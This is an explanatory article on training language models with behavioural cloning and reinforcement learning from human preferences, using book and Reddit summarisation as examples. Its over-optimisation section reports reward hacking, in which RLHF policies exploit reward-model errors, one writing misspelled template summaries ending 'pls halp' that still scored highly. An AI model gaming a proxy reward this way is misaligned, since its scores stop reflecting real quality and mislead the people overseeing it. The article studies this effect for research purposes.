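# Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning from human preferences for training language models on hard-to-specify tasks

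## The two training methods and the tasks they are used for

Behavioural cloning (BC) and reinforcement learning from human preferences (RLHF) are two ways to train language models on tasks for which nobody can write a formula for success. In BC, people write examples of good output and the model learns to imitate them. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Both methods come after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers often use BC first, then RLHF.

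A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. For an input x, such as a document to summarise, the model defines a distribution π(y | x) over all possible outputs y. This distribution is called a policy, a term taken from reinforcement learning. BC and RLHF both change the policy to make some outputs more likely and others less likely, but they use different evidence to do so.

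### Why no program can grade a summary

In a video game, a program can compute the score, and in many mathematics problems it can compare the final answer with the correct one. Such an automatic check supplies a verifiable reward. There is no equivalent check for a summary of a novel. Thousands of different summaries would be acceptable, and a good one has to pick out the events that matter, keep straight who did what to whom, and convey what the book is about. Summarising a novel is therefore a hard-to-specify task, one where the training signal has to come from human demonstrations or judgements. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) considers easier proxies, such as counting on-topic words or checking sentences one by one, but warns that these usually track the real goal less well and can have unintended consequences once a model optimises them.

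Having people write or judge summaries of whole books directly is expensive because they have to read the books. Wu and colleagues estimated that each data point would cost more than 50 times as much as with their own method, which splits the book into pieces. *FABLES* (2024), a study of whether model summaries of books are faithful to them, avoided this problem by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. They checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books.

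An automatic score avoids the expense of human judgement. The standard one for summaries is ROUGE. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) explains that it measures how many words, word sequences or longer subsequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE can therefore score a false summary above a true one. If the reference is "the detective arrests the butler", the false sentence "the butler arrests the detective" gets full marks on single words and shares three of the four word pairs. The true sentence "an investigator takes the manservant into custody" shares only the word "the".

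Real data show the same weakness. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed used ROUGE. When they scored people's summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents, the subsequence version of ROUGE averaged between 25 and 29 out of 100 on their three datasets, so a low score is poor evidence of a bad summary. Changing the reference could change which system scored highest. Correlation with human ratings of individual summaries ranged from weak to none, and it was lower for modern language models than for older systems. The raters also tended to score the language models' summaries above the human references, an improvement that a measure of similarity to the reference cannot detect.

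*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that ROUGE became less useful as summaries improved. ROUGE agreed with the labellers paid to compare summaries on about 57% of pairs from a BC policy, but only about 50% of pairs from an RLHF policy, which is no better than chance.

Newer automatic checks use a language model to assess summaries, which works much better than counting words. In *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes questions about the document and tries to answer them from the summary alone, then writes questions about the summary and looks for the answers in the document. On long-document benchmarks, the resulting scores reached rank correlations with human ratings of up to 0.74 for coverage and 0.68 for factual consistency, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the model chooses which six to twelve questions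 to ask about a document that may run to 27,000 words, and it decides what counts as an answer. The score is therefore still a model's judgement of quality and needs to be checked against human judgements.

### Behavioural cloning

BC starts from a set of demonstrations: inputs x, each paired with an output y that a person, or sometimes a stronger model, has written for the policy to imitate. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

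E[ −log π(y | x) ],

where E stands for the average over the demonstrations. The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so this quantity is a sum with one term for each token. A token to which the policy gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the places where the demonstrator wrote something the policy found unlikely.

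Papers on language models usually call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that SFT is closely related to the behavioural cloning that robotics and reinforcement-learning researchers have known since the early 1990s, because in both the learner copies an expert and never sees a reward. The formula has no term for quality, so every demonstration carries the same weight. The loss is lowest when the policy produces each kind of output exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

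### Reinforcement learning from human preferences

RLHF trains a model to produce text that people prefer, rather than to predict what a person would write. Researchers first developed the approach in simple simulated settings such as Atari games and robotics tasks, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, in which labellers picked the best of four samples. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of a text. Summarisation took 60,000, and the resulting model mostly copied sentences from the source because the labellers had favoured copying.

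Stiennon and colleagues developed the version of the method that later work used as a template. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with a BC policy trained on summaries that posters had written of their own posts, then took three further steps.

To collect comparisons, the researchers drew pairs of summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the BC policy and the post's original author. A labeller then chose the better summary in each pair. The researchers instructed labellers to give most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and least to style. They gathered 64,832 comparisons. Two labellers who saw the same pair agreed about 72% of the time, so the data are quite noisy.

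**Fitting a reward model.** The reward model r(x, y) is a copy of the BC policy with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of summary y for post x. To connect scores with choices, Stiennon and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

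Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each summary, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred summary and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

−E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ].

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it so that the human reference summaries scored 0 on average. The fitted model could detect a kind of error that word counting misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) scored the original higher 97% of the time.

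**Optimising the policy.** The policy now writes summaries of its own, and the reward model scores each one when it is complete. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the summaries that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

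Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the BC policy it started from. The logarithm is positive when π assigns an output a higher probability than π₀ does. Its average over samples from π is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, at which a summary that is 100 times more likely under π than under π₀ loses about 0.23 points of reward.

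They gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are informative. If the penalty is too weak, the policy over-optimises, and the score keeps rising while people judge the summaries to be getting worse.

A reward model can also be used without training the policy further. In best-of-n, the BC policy writes n outputs, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. This moves computation from training to use, because every answer takes n attempts. The KL divergence from the BC policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and it comes close to that limit when no single output has much probability. The limit grows slowly with n. For n = 512 it is 5.2, while the final PPO policy of the same size in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments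 had a KL divergence of 18. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that uses neither a separate reward model nor sampling. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones.

### A worked example with three summaries

Suppose that only three summaries of a document are possible. The BC policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the summary that demonstrators wrote least often is the one that people like best. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both state:

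π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

With β = 1, the three products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row below.

| Policy | First summary (score 0) | Second summary (score 1) | Third summary (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
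| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

More BC on demonstrations with the same mix would not change the first row, because the BC loss does not use the scores. The KL-penalised optimum shifts probability towards the third summary, by an amount that depends on β. At β = 1, a policy that always wrote the third summary would score 2 points minus a penalty of 1.61, for a net 0.39. This is less than the 0.70 for the unchanged BC policy and the 1.03 for the mixture in the second row. At β = 0.25, the same penalty shrinks to 0.40, and it becomes worthwhile to write the third summary almost every time. Best-of-4 gives a result close to the β = 1 policy, because the third summary is selected whenever it appears at least once in four draws, which happens 59% of the time.

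Because the formula multiplies the old probability, an output that has zero probability under the BC policy stays at zero, however high its score. RLHF of this kind redistributes probability among outputs that the starting policy can already produce, which is one reason the quality of the BC stage matters.

With three summaries, the optimum takes a minute to work out. A real policy has too many possible outputs for anyone to compute the sum over all of them, so PPO has to approach the optimum by trial and error. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that a significant gap remained after two million samples, though longer training largely closed it.

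### Two choices that usually change together

BC and RLHF differ in both their data and their training procedure. BC uses demonstrations, while RLHF uses comparisons. BC is trained offline, on a fixed set of texts, while RLHF is trained on-policy, on samples that the current policy has just produced. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of the field on the same separation. It sorts methods first by whether the training texts come from outside the model ("off-policy", in its vocabulary) or from the model itself, and treats the form of the supervision as a further description. Combining the two kinds of data with the two procedures gives four cells.

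| | Offline: a fixed set of texts | On-policy: samples from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | BC | SPIN |
| **Comparisons** | DPO on a fixed set of pairs | RLHF with a reward model and PPO |

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant of SPIN that uses each demonstration as the preferred output and a fresh sample from the policy as the rejected one, so the model trains on its own outputs without anyone comparing them. DPO counts as offline even when the pairs came from the BC policy, because the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes during training.

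The usual comparison between BC and RLHF changes both of the table's variables at once, so a win for RLHF could come from either. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the BC policy learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the RLHF policy also learned from thousands of hours of judgements by paid, supervised labellers. The researchers acknowledged that a fair test would have spent similar labeller time on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford.

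Experiments that stay within one row show that the procedure matters by itself. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared on-policy and offline preference learning under controlled conditions. The on-policy methods did better, and the gap persisted with larger policies. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept a plain supervised objective and changed only the source of the texts. Training on fresh samples from the current policy shortened the model's reasoning and preserved its accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset shortened the reasoning only modestly and substantially reduced performance. A program can check the answers in that task, so the effect may not be the same size for summaries.

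Best-of-n isn't in the table because it doesn't train the policy, but it helps separate the effects of the two axes. Comparing it with plain BC shows what preference comparisons add when the policy stays fixed, though best-of-n needs extra computation for each answer. To see what on-policy training adds, best-of-n can be compared with PPO using the same reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this and found that their labellers judged the two about equally good at the same average reward.

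## What a model learns by imitating demonstrations

Behavioural cloning can lower its loss in only one way, by making the policy's outputs more like the demonstrators'. Write p(y | x) for how often the demonstrators would produce output y for input x. The average loss then splits into two parts:

E[ −log π(y | x) ] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

The entropy H(p) measures how much the demonstrators' outputs vary, and training cannot change it. Training can reduce only KL(p ‖ π), the KL divergence between the demonstrators' distribution and the policy's.

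### Careless demonstrations and unimportant words

If one demonstration in ten is careless, a policy that writes careless summaries only 1% of the time is better than its demonstrators. But its average loss is about 0.14 higher than that of a policy that writes them 10% of the time, because its loss is 0.10 lower on each good demonstration and 2.3 higher on each careless one. A policy that never writes a careless summary has an infinite loss. Likelihood training therefore spreads probability over everything the demonstrators did, including their careless work.

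The KL penalty in RLHF penalises dropped outputs far less than the BC loss does, because it averages over the policy's own samples. A policy that never wrote careless summaries would have a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats from an otherwise identical one that wrote them 10% of the time. RLHF can therefore remove a bad behaviour with little penalty if the reward model scores it low, whereas in BC someone has to remove the bad examples from the data.

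Stiennon and colleagues did some of this filtering, keeping 123,169 of about 3 million Reddit posts and excluding very short summaries, which were usually poor. Their labellers still gave the top mark of 7 out of 7 to just 23% of the remaining human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter BC policy trained on such summaries earned the top mark 20% of the time.

The loss also gives every token equal weight. Suppose one token in a summary of a detective novel names the murderer. Raising the probability of the right name from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.68, while raising twenty tokens of routine phrasing from 0.50 to 0.52 lowers it by 0.78, so training favours the phrasing. Stiennon and colleagues likewise object that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym. A policy with unlimited data and capacity would get both the name and the phrasing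 right. The problem arises because real policies fit the demonstrations imperfectly, and the loss does not confine their errors to places where they do little harm.

### Why a lower temperature helps

Changing how the policy picks its tokens after training can undo some of the damage. At temperature T, the sampler replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the policy as it is, lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and a temperature of 0 always selects the most likely one.

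Sampling at a lower temperature helps when the policy is unlikely to make a mistake at any given position. Suppose that at each of 100 positions in a summary, the policy assigns 98% probability to a sound token and 2% to a damaging one. At temperature 1, only 13% of summaries contain no damaging tokens. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a damaging token at each position falls to 0.04%, and 96% of summaries contain none.

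Wu and colleagues sampled summaries of single book passages from BC policies at different temperatures and had labellers rate them. The best temperature was about 0.6 for the 6-billion-parameter model and about 0.3 for the 175-billion-parameter one. On whole books, where they tried 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the smaller model again did best at 0.6, while the larger one did about equally well at all three. For the much shorter Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found very low temperatures best and used 0 for their final evaluations. The best temperature evidently depends on the model and the task, so a comparison that samples the BC policy at an untuned temperature may understate how well BC can perform.

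Lowering the temperature makes common outputs more common, which improves quality only if the common outputs are the good ones. In the earlier example with three summaries, the BC policy gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to summaries that scored 0, 1 and 2. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the average score drops from 0.70 to 0.45. Training with a reward model would have shifted probability toward the higher-scoring summaries instead.

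### Whether an imitator can beat its demonstrators

If the loss is lowest when the policy matches its demonstrators, imitation seems unable to surpass them. This is true on average at temperature 1, because a perfect imitator samples from the demonstrators' own distribution and so has their average quality.

At lower temperatures the argument fails if the demonstrators make different mistakes. If a hundred people each have a 70% chance of getting a plot point right, and their wrong versions all differ, the policy learns to assign a probability of about 0.7 to the right version and about 0.01 to each wrong one. At temperature 0 it produces the right version every time, much as a majority vote would, and is more accurate than the typical demonstrator.

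Averaging does not correct mistakes that demonstrators share. If 60% of them leave out the same subplot because it is dull, the policy at temperature 0 always leaves it out, and so does worse on this point than the demonstrators do on average. Averaging also does not pick out excellent work. If one writer in ten is outstanding, a low temperature suppresses the outstanding summaries along with the errors, because both are uncommon.

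The evidence that imitators exceed their demonstrators on summaries is weak. Stiennon and colleagues found that T5, a language model fine-tuned on reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, wrote better summaries than those references when sampled at low temperature. But their labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, so the references were easy to beat, and T5 copied extensively from the articles. On Reddit posts, where simple copying does poorly, labellers preferred the summaries of a 13-billion-parameter BC policy to the human ones only 43% of the time, even at temperature 0. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, wrote answers that people preferred to its demonstrators', but a reward model had chosen those answers from many samples.

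### Errors that compound

During training, a BC policy predicts each token from text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Once it writes something no demonstrator would have written, such as the wrong heir's name in the second sentence of a summary, its context is unlike its training data, and further errors become more likely.

The classical analysis of this problem is by Ross and Bagnell (2010). As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it, the gap between the demonstrator's expected reward and the policy's is at most on the order of

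R · H · ε,

where H is the number of steps (here, tokens), R is the largest possible total reward, and ε is the policy's error rate per step in contexts that the demonstrator produced. If every token can earn up to one point, then R = H and the bound grows with the square of the length.

If the policy errs once in 10,000 tokens and everything after the first error is worthless, it loses about 12 tokens on average in a text of 500 and about 48 in a text of 1,000. The loss grows roughly with the square of the length because doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance of an error and the amount of text that an error can ruin. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss does grow this fast in some problems.

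Roboticists have a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels. If a single mistake is easy to recover from, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. For text, people would have to supply the next word for drafts that already contain mistakes.

Foster and colleagues showed that the square is avoidable without any such interaction. They analysed BC with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. For a demonstrator who always responds to the same situation in the same way, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

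8R · log( 2|Π| / δ ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses between. The length H does not appear.

Foster and colleagues bound the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an output, whereas the classical argument combines an error rate per token with a worst-case assumption about everything that follows an error. If the probability of a departure is 2%, the policy matches the demonstrator in the other 98% of cases, so the expected loss is at most 2% of R even if every departure is as bad as possible. The logarithmic loss adds up over the whole demonstration, so minimising it directly controls this probability.

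The result assumes that one of the available policies reproduces the demonstrator exactly, a condition called realizability. It also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, so that longer outputs do not by themselves add parameters to learn. Finally, it assumes that R stays fixed as outputs get longer. This assumption suits a summary that receives one overall grade, but if every sentence earns its own reward, the bound grows in proportion to length.

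The guarantee is also weaker when demonstrators vary, as human writers do. The gap then shrinks in general with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If rewards also accumulate token by token, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues proved that letting the learner query the demonstrator cannot, in general, remove this need for extra demonstrations.

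Foster and colleagues' experiments support the theory for control tasks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not significantly increase the imitator's shortfall. In a small language test, one transformer learned from another to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator did worse on longer sequences, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. This is consistent with the theorem, but the same problem may arise in summarising novels, where a longer summary also has more to get right.

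Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which the expert's behaviour is complicated and variable, but a simple rule is enough to act well. A learner that tries actions and sees how valuable the expert considers them solves the problem in a few episodes. Without such feedback on its own attempts, a learner needs more demonstrations the more complex the expert's behaviour is. They call their constructions somewhat contrived, but the example shows that copying an expert's full range of behaviour can be much harder than performing as well as the expert.

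### Demonstrations that use facts the model lacks

People who write demonstrations know things that the model does not, which casts doubt on the assumption that some available policy can reproduce the demonstrations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that this mismatch teaches models to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) raised this concern earlier.

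Suppose a demonstrator answers "Who founded Science of Mind?" with "Ernest Holmes". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to use what it has learned. If not, the example teaches it to answer other questions of this form with a confident name. After enough such examples, the model will give a plausible name whether or not it has learned the answer. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" when the model has learned the answer teaches it to withhold answers. Demonstrators cannot easily avoid either error because they can't see which facts the model has learned.

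This problem can affect summarising too, even though the facts are in the document, because a demonstrator may have read more of the document than the model receives. In the book project, labellers often summarised consecutive passages in one sitting, so they had seen more context than the model would get for the same passage. Wu and colleagues later listed this mismatch among their mistakes.

**Training on unknown facts.** Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first sorted the facts by how reliably the model already answered questions about them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact highly known if the most likely answer was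 always right, maybe known if it was sometimes right, weakly known if only random samples were ever right, and unknown if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets from each category and measured its accuracy on new questions, once at the best point in training ("early") and once after 50 passes through the data ("late").

| Training examples | All test questions, early | All test questions, late | Highly known facts, early | Highly known facts, late |
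|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got wrong nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. The harm came late because the model was slow to learn unknown facts. In mixed datasets, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped early, but helped a lot if training ran to the end.

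Gekhman and colleagues summarised the mixed runs with a linear fit:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. With an even mixture, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything would score about 36.4%. The pattern also held, with smaller coefficients, for types of question that were absent from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation.

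Lower accuracy could reflect forgetting or a learned habit of guessing, but a further experiment by Gekhman and colleagues points towards guessing. They took an even mixture of known and unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between early and late training. With the new labels, accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%. However, the model answered only 58.7% of questions at the early point, so it gave about 36 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with 43 with the original answers. The study used one model and short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues caution that filtering out unknown examples still needs testing on long texts.

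Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing habit more directly, using Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that when a model cannot learn the answer to each unfamiliar question, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions usually get. In one multiple-choice experiment, they spread the correct answers to familiar training questions evenly over A to D and split those to unfamiliar ones evenly between B and C. On new questions, the model favoured the right answer when the topic was familiar, and its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the topic became less familiar.

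They then used trivia questions to test whether it matters which examples are labelled "I don't know". When the unfamiliar examples had this label, the model answered familiar questions and increasingly declined unfamiliar ones. When the same number of randomly chosen examples had it instead, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at similar rates. Demonstration writers therefore need to use "I don't know" as the answer to questions that the particular model being trained can't answer.

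*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for mixing types of knowledge in training, and examines the effect separately by type of knowledge and by task. It also cites a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This suggests that some errors come from the model repeating new facts where they don't belong, in addition to any that come from a general habit of guessing.

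In reinforcement learning, the trainer decides how heavily to penalise a wrong answer relative to an abstention, and this affects whether the model guesses. Kang and colleagues gave one policy 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess on a four-way question then earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining, and the policy guessed when questions were unfamiliar. When abstentions earned 0, the policy learned to abstain. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

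Comparisons between outputs do not explicitly set such a penalty. The Decoder, reporting Schulman's views on hallucination, notes that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but does not effectively indicate how much better or more correct it is. The people ranking the answers may also lack the information to check a claim.

Kang and colleagues extended the test to longer texts by having models write biographies and plot summaries from memory. An automatic fact-checker counted the true and false statements. After BC on reference texts, 47% of the statements in biographies and 45% of those in plot summaries were true. Further training by reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 54% when the reward model was trained on the fact-checker's labels for another model's outputs, and to 64% and 80% when it was trained on labels for outputs of the same base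 model. The same base model's outputs were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. When asked about the obscure puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the BC policy invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the policy trained with the second reward model gave a vaguer answer that did mention puppets. Only the reinforcement-learning policies were trained using the fact-checker, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from training on the policy's own samples.

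## What a model learns by optimising a preference reward

A policy trained on its own scored outputs can improve on its demonstrators, but it also learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

### One round of training

In each round, the policy writes summaries of a batch of posts, the reward model scores them, and subtracting the KL penalty gives each summary's reward R(x, y). The trainer then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

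E[ ( R(x, y) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here E is the average over the policy's samples, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the probability of output y rises fastest. The baseline b(x) estimates the reward the policy usually gets on input x, so only samples with a higher reward than b(x) become more likely. The BC update contains the same ∇ log π(y | x), but it averages over demonstrations and gives each a weight of 1.

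In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) sample several outputs for each input and use the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. Suppose four summaries of a post earn 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. Their weights in the update are +0.80, +0.53, −0.27 and −1.07. The update makes the third summary less likely even though its reward is positive, because the policy usually does better on that post.

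Stiennon and colleagues used PPO with a value function, a separate network that predicts the final reward from the text written so far. They started this network as a copy of the reward model. PPO also clips its updates so that one batch cannot move the policy very far (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). PPO then samples the next batch from the updated policy. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way took about 320 GPU-days.

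### What the reward adds to imitation

RLHF gives the policy feedback on its own mistakes. If the policy names the wrong heir in a summary, a reward model that detects the error gives the whole summary a low score, and the wrong name becomes less likely. BC provides no such feedback, because it trains only on what demonstrators wrote. Stiennon and colleagues expected learning from preferences to be especially important for long outputs, where a BC policy can drift further from its training data.

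The reward also applies to the output as a whole. In the BC loss, a murderer's name counts for no more than any other token, but a wrong name can change a reader's opinion of an entire summary. To test whether their reward model was sensitive to such small changes, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of labellers preferred it 84.1% of the time. However, a single number does not identify which words were at fault, so the policy has to learn this from many samples, with help from the value function.

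The reward can move the policy towards outputs that demonstrators rarely wrote. Labellers gave the top mark of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy, about twice the share for the human summaries or for the BC policy of the same size. They preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the human ones 61% of the time, but preferred those from a BC policy ten times larger only 43% of the time.

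RLHF might achieve this simply by making the policy more confident in what it already tends to write, an effect known as distribution sharpening. Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation on mathematics problems by training models with two different rewards, one for correct answers and one equal to the probability that the original model gave to the output. The reward for correct answers brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 66.9% accuracy on a standard test. Sharpening peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training, largely because the most probable outputs tended to be very short. The reward for correct answers also did consistently better with a different model on harder competition problems.

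Stiennon and colleagues' data on summarisation, a task with no correct answer to check, are also evidence against sharpening as a full explanation. Labellers comparing pairs of summaries from the RLHF policy preferred the one more probable under the BC policy no more than half the time. The larger reward model predicted their choice on 62% of such pairs, so it supplied information that the BC policy's probabilities did not.

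### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons between a fairly narrow range of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could rely on their reward model by training several policies against an early version of it, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

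One of these policies, at a KL divergence of 250, wrote summaries to a bizarre template. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics includes the phrase "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent contain similar misspellings and the same triple question marks and closing "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, which may partly explain why they scored well.

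This problem also affects rewards that aren't learned. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE instead of a learned reward, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

**Measuring the curve.** Tracing the rise and fall of quality precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

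best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start of optimisation, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The coefficient α measures how fast the gold score improves with distance, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Each method has its own α and β, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The formula for reinforcement learning is unreliable very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

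The coefficients depend on the reward model. For illustration, take α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 in the formula for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here. At a KL divergence of 148, the policy is no better than it was at the start. The proxy score does not show this decline, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

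Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning stayed about the same. In the example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the curve's peak to a KL divergence of about 106 and raises the maximum gain from 0.90 to 1.55. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

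Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores. If noise has half the variance of true quality, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero, outputs that the proxy scores at 3 have an average true quality of 2. This noise slows improvement but cannot reverse it. Quality falls only with the second kind of error, which occurs when the policy reaches outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length no longer improves the answer.

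Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits over-optimisation without making the reward model more reliable.

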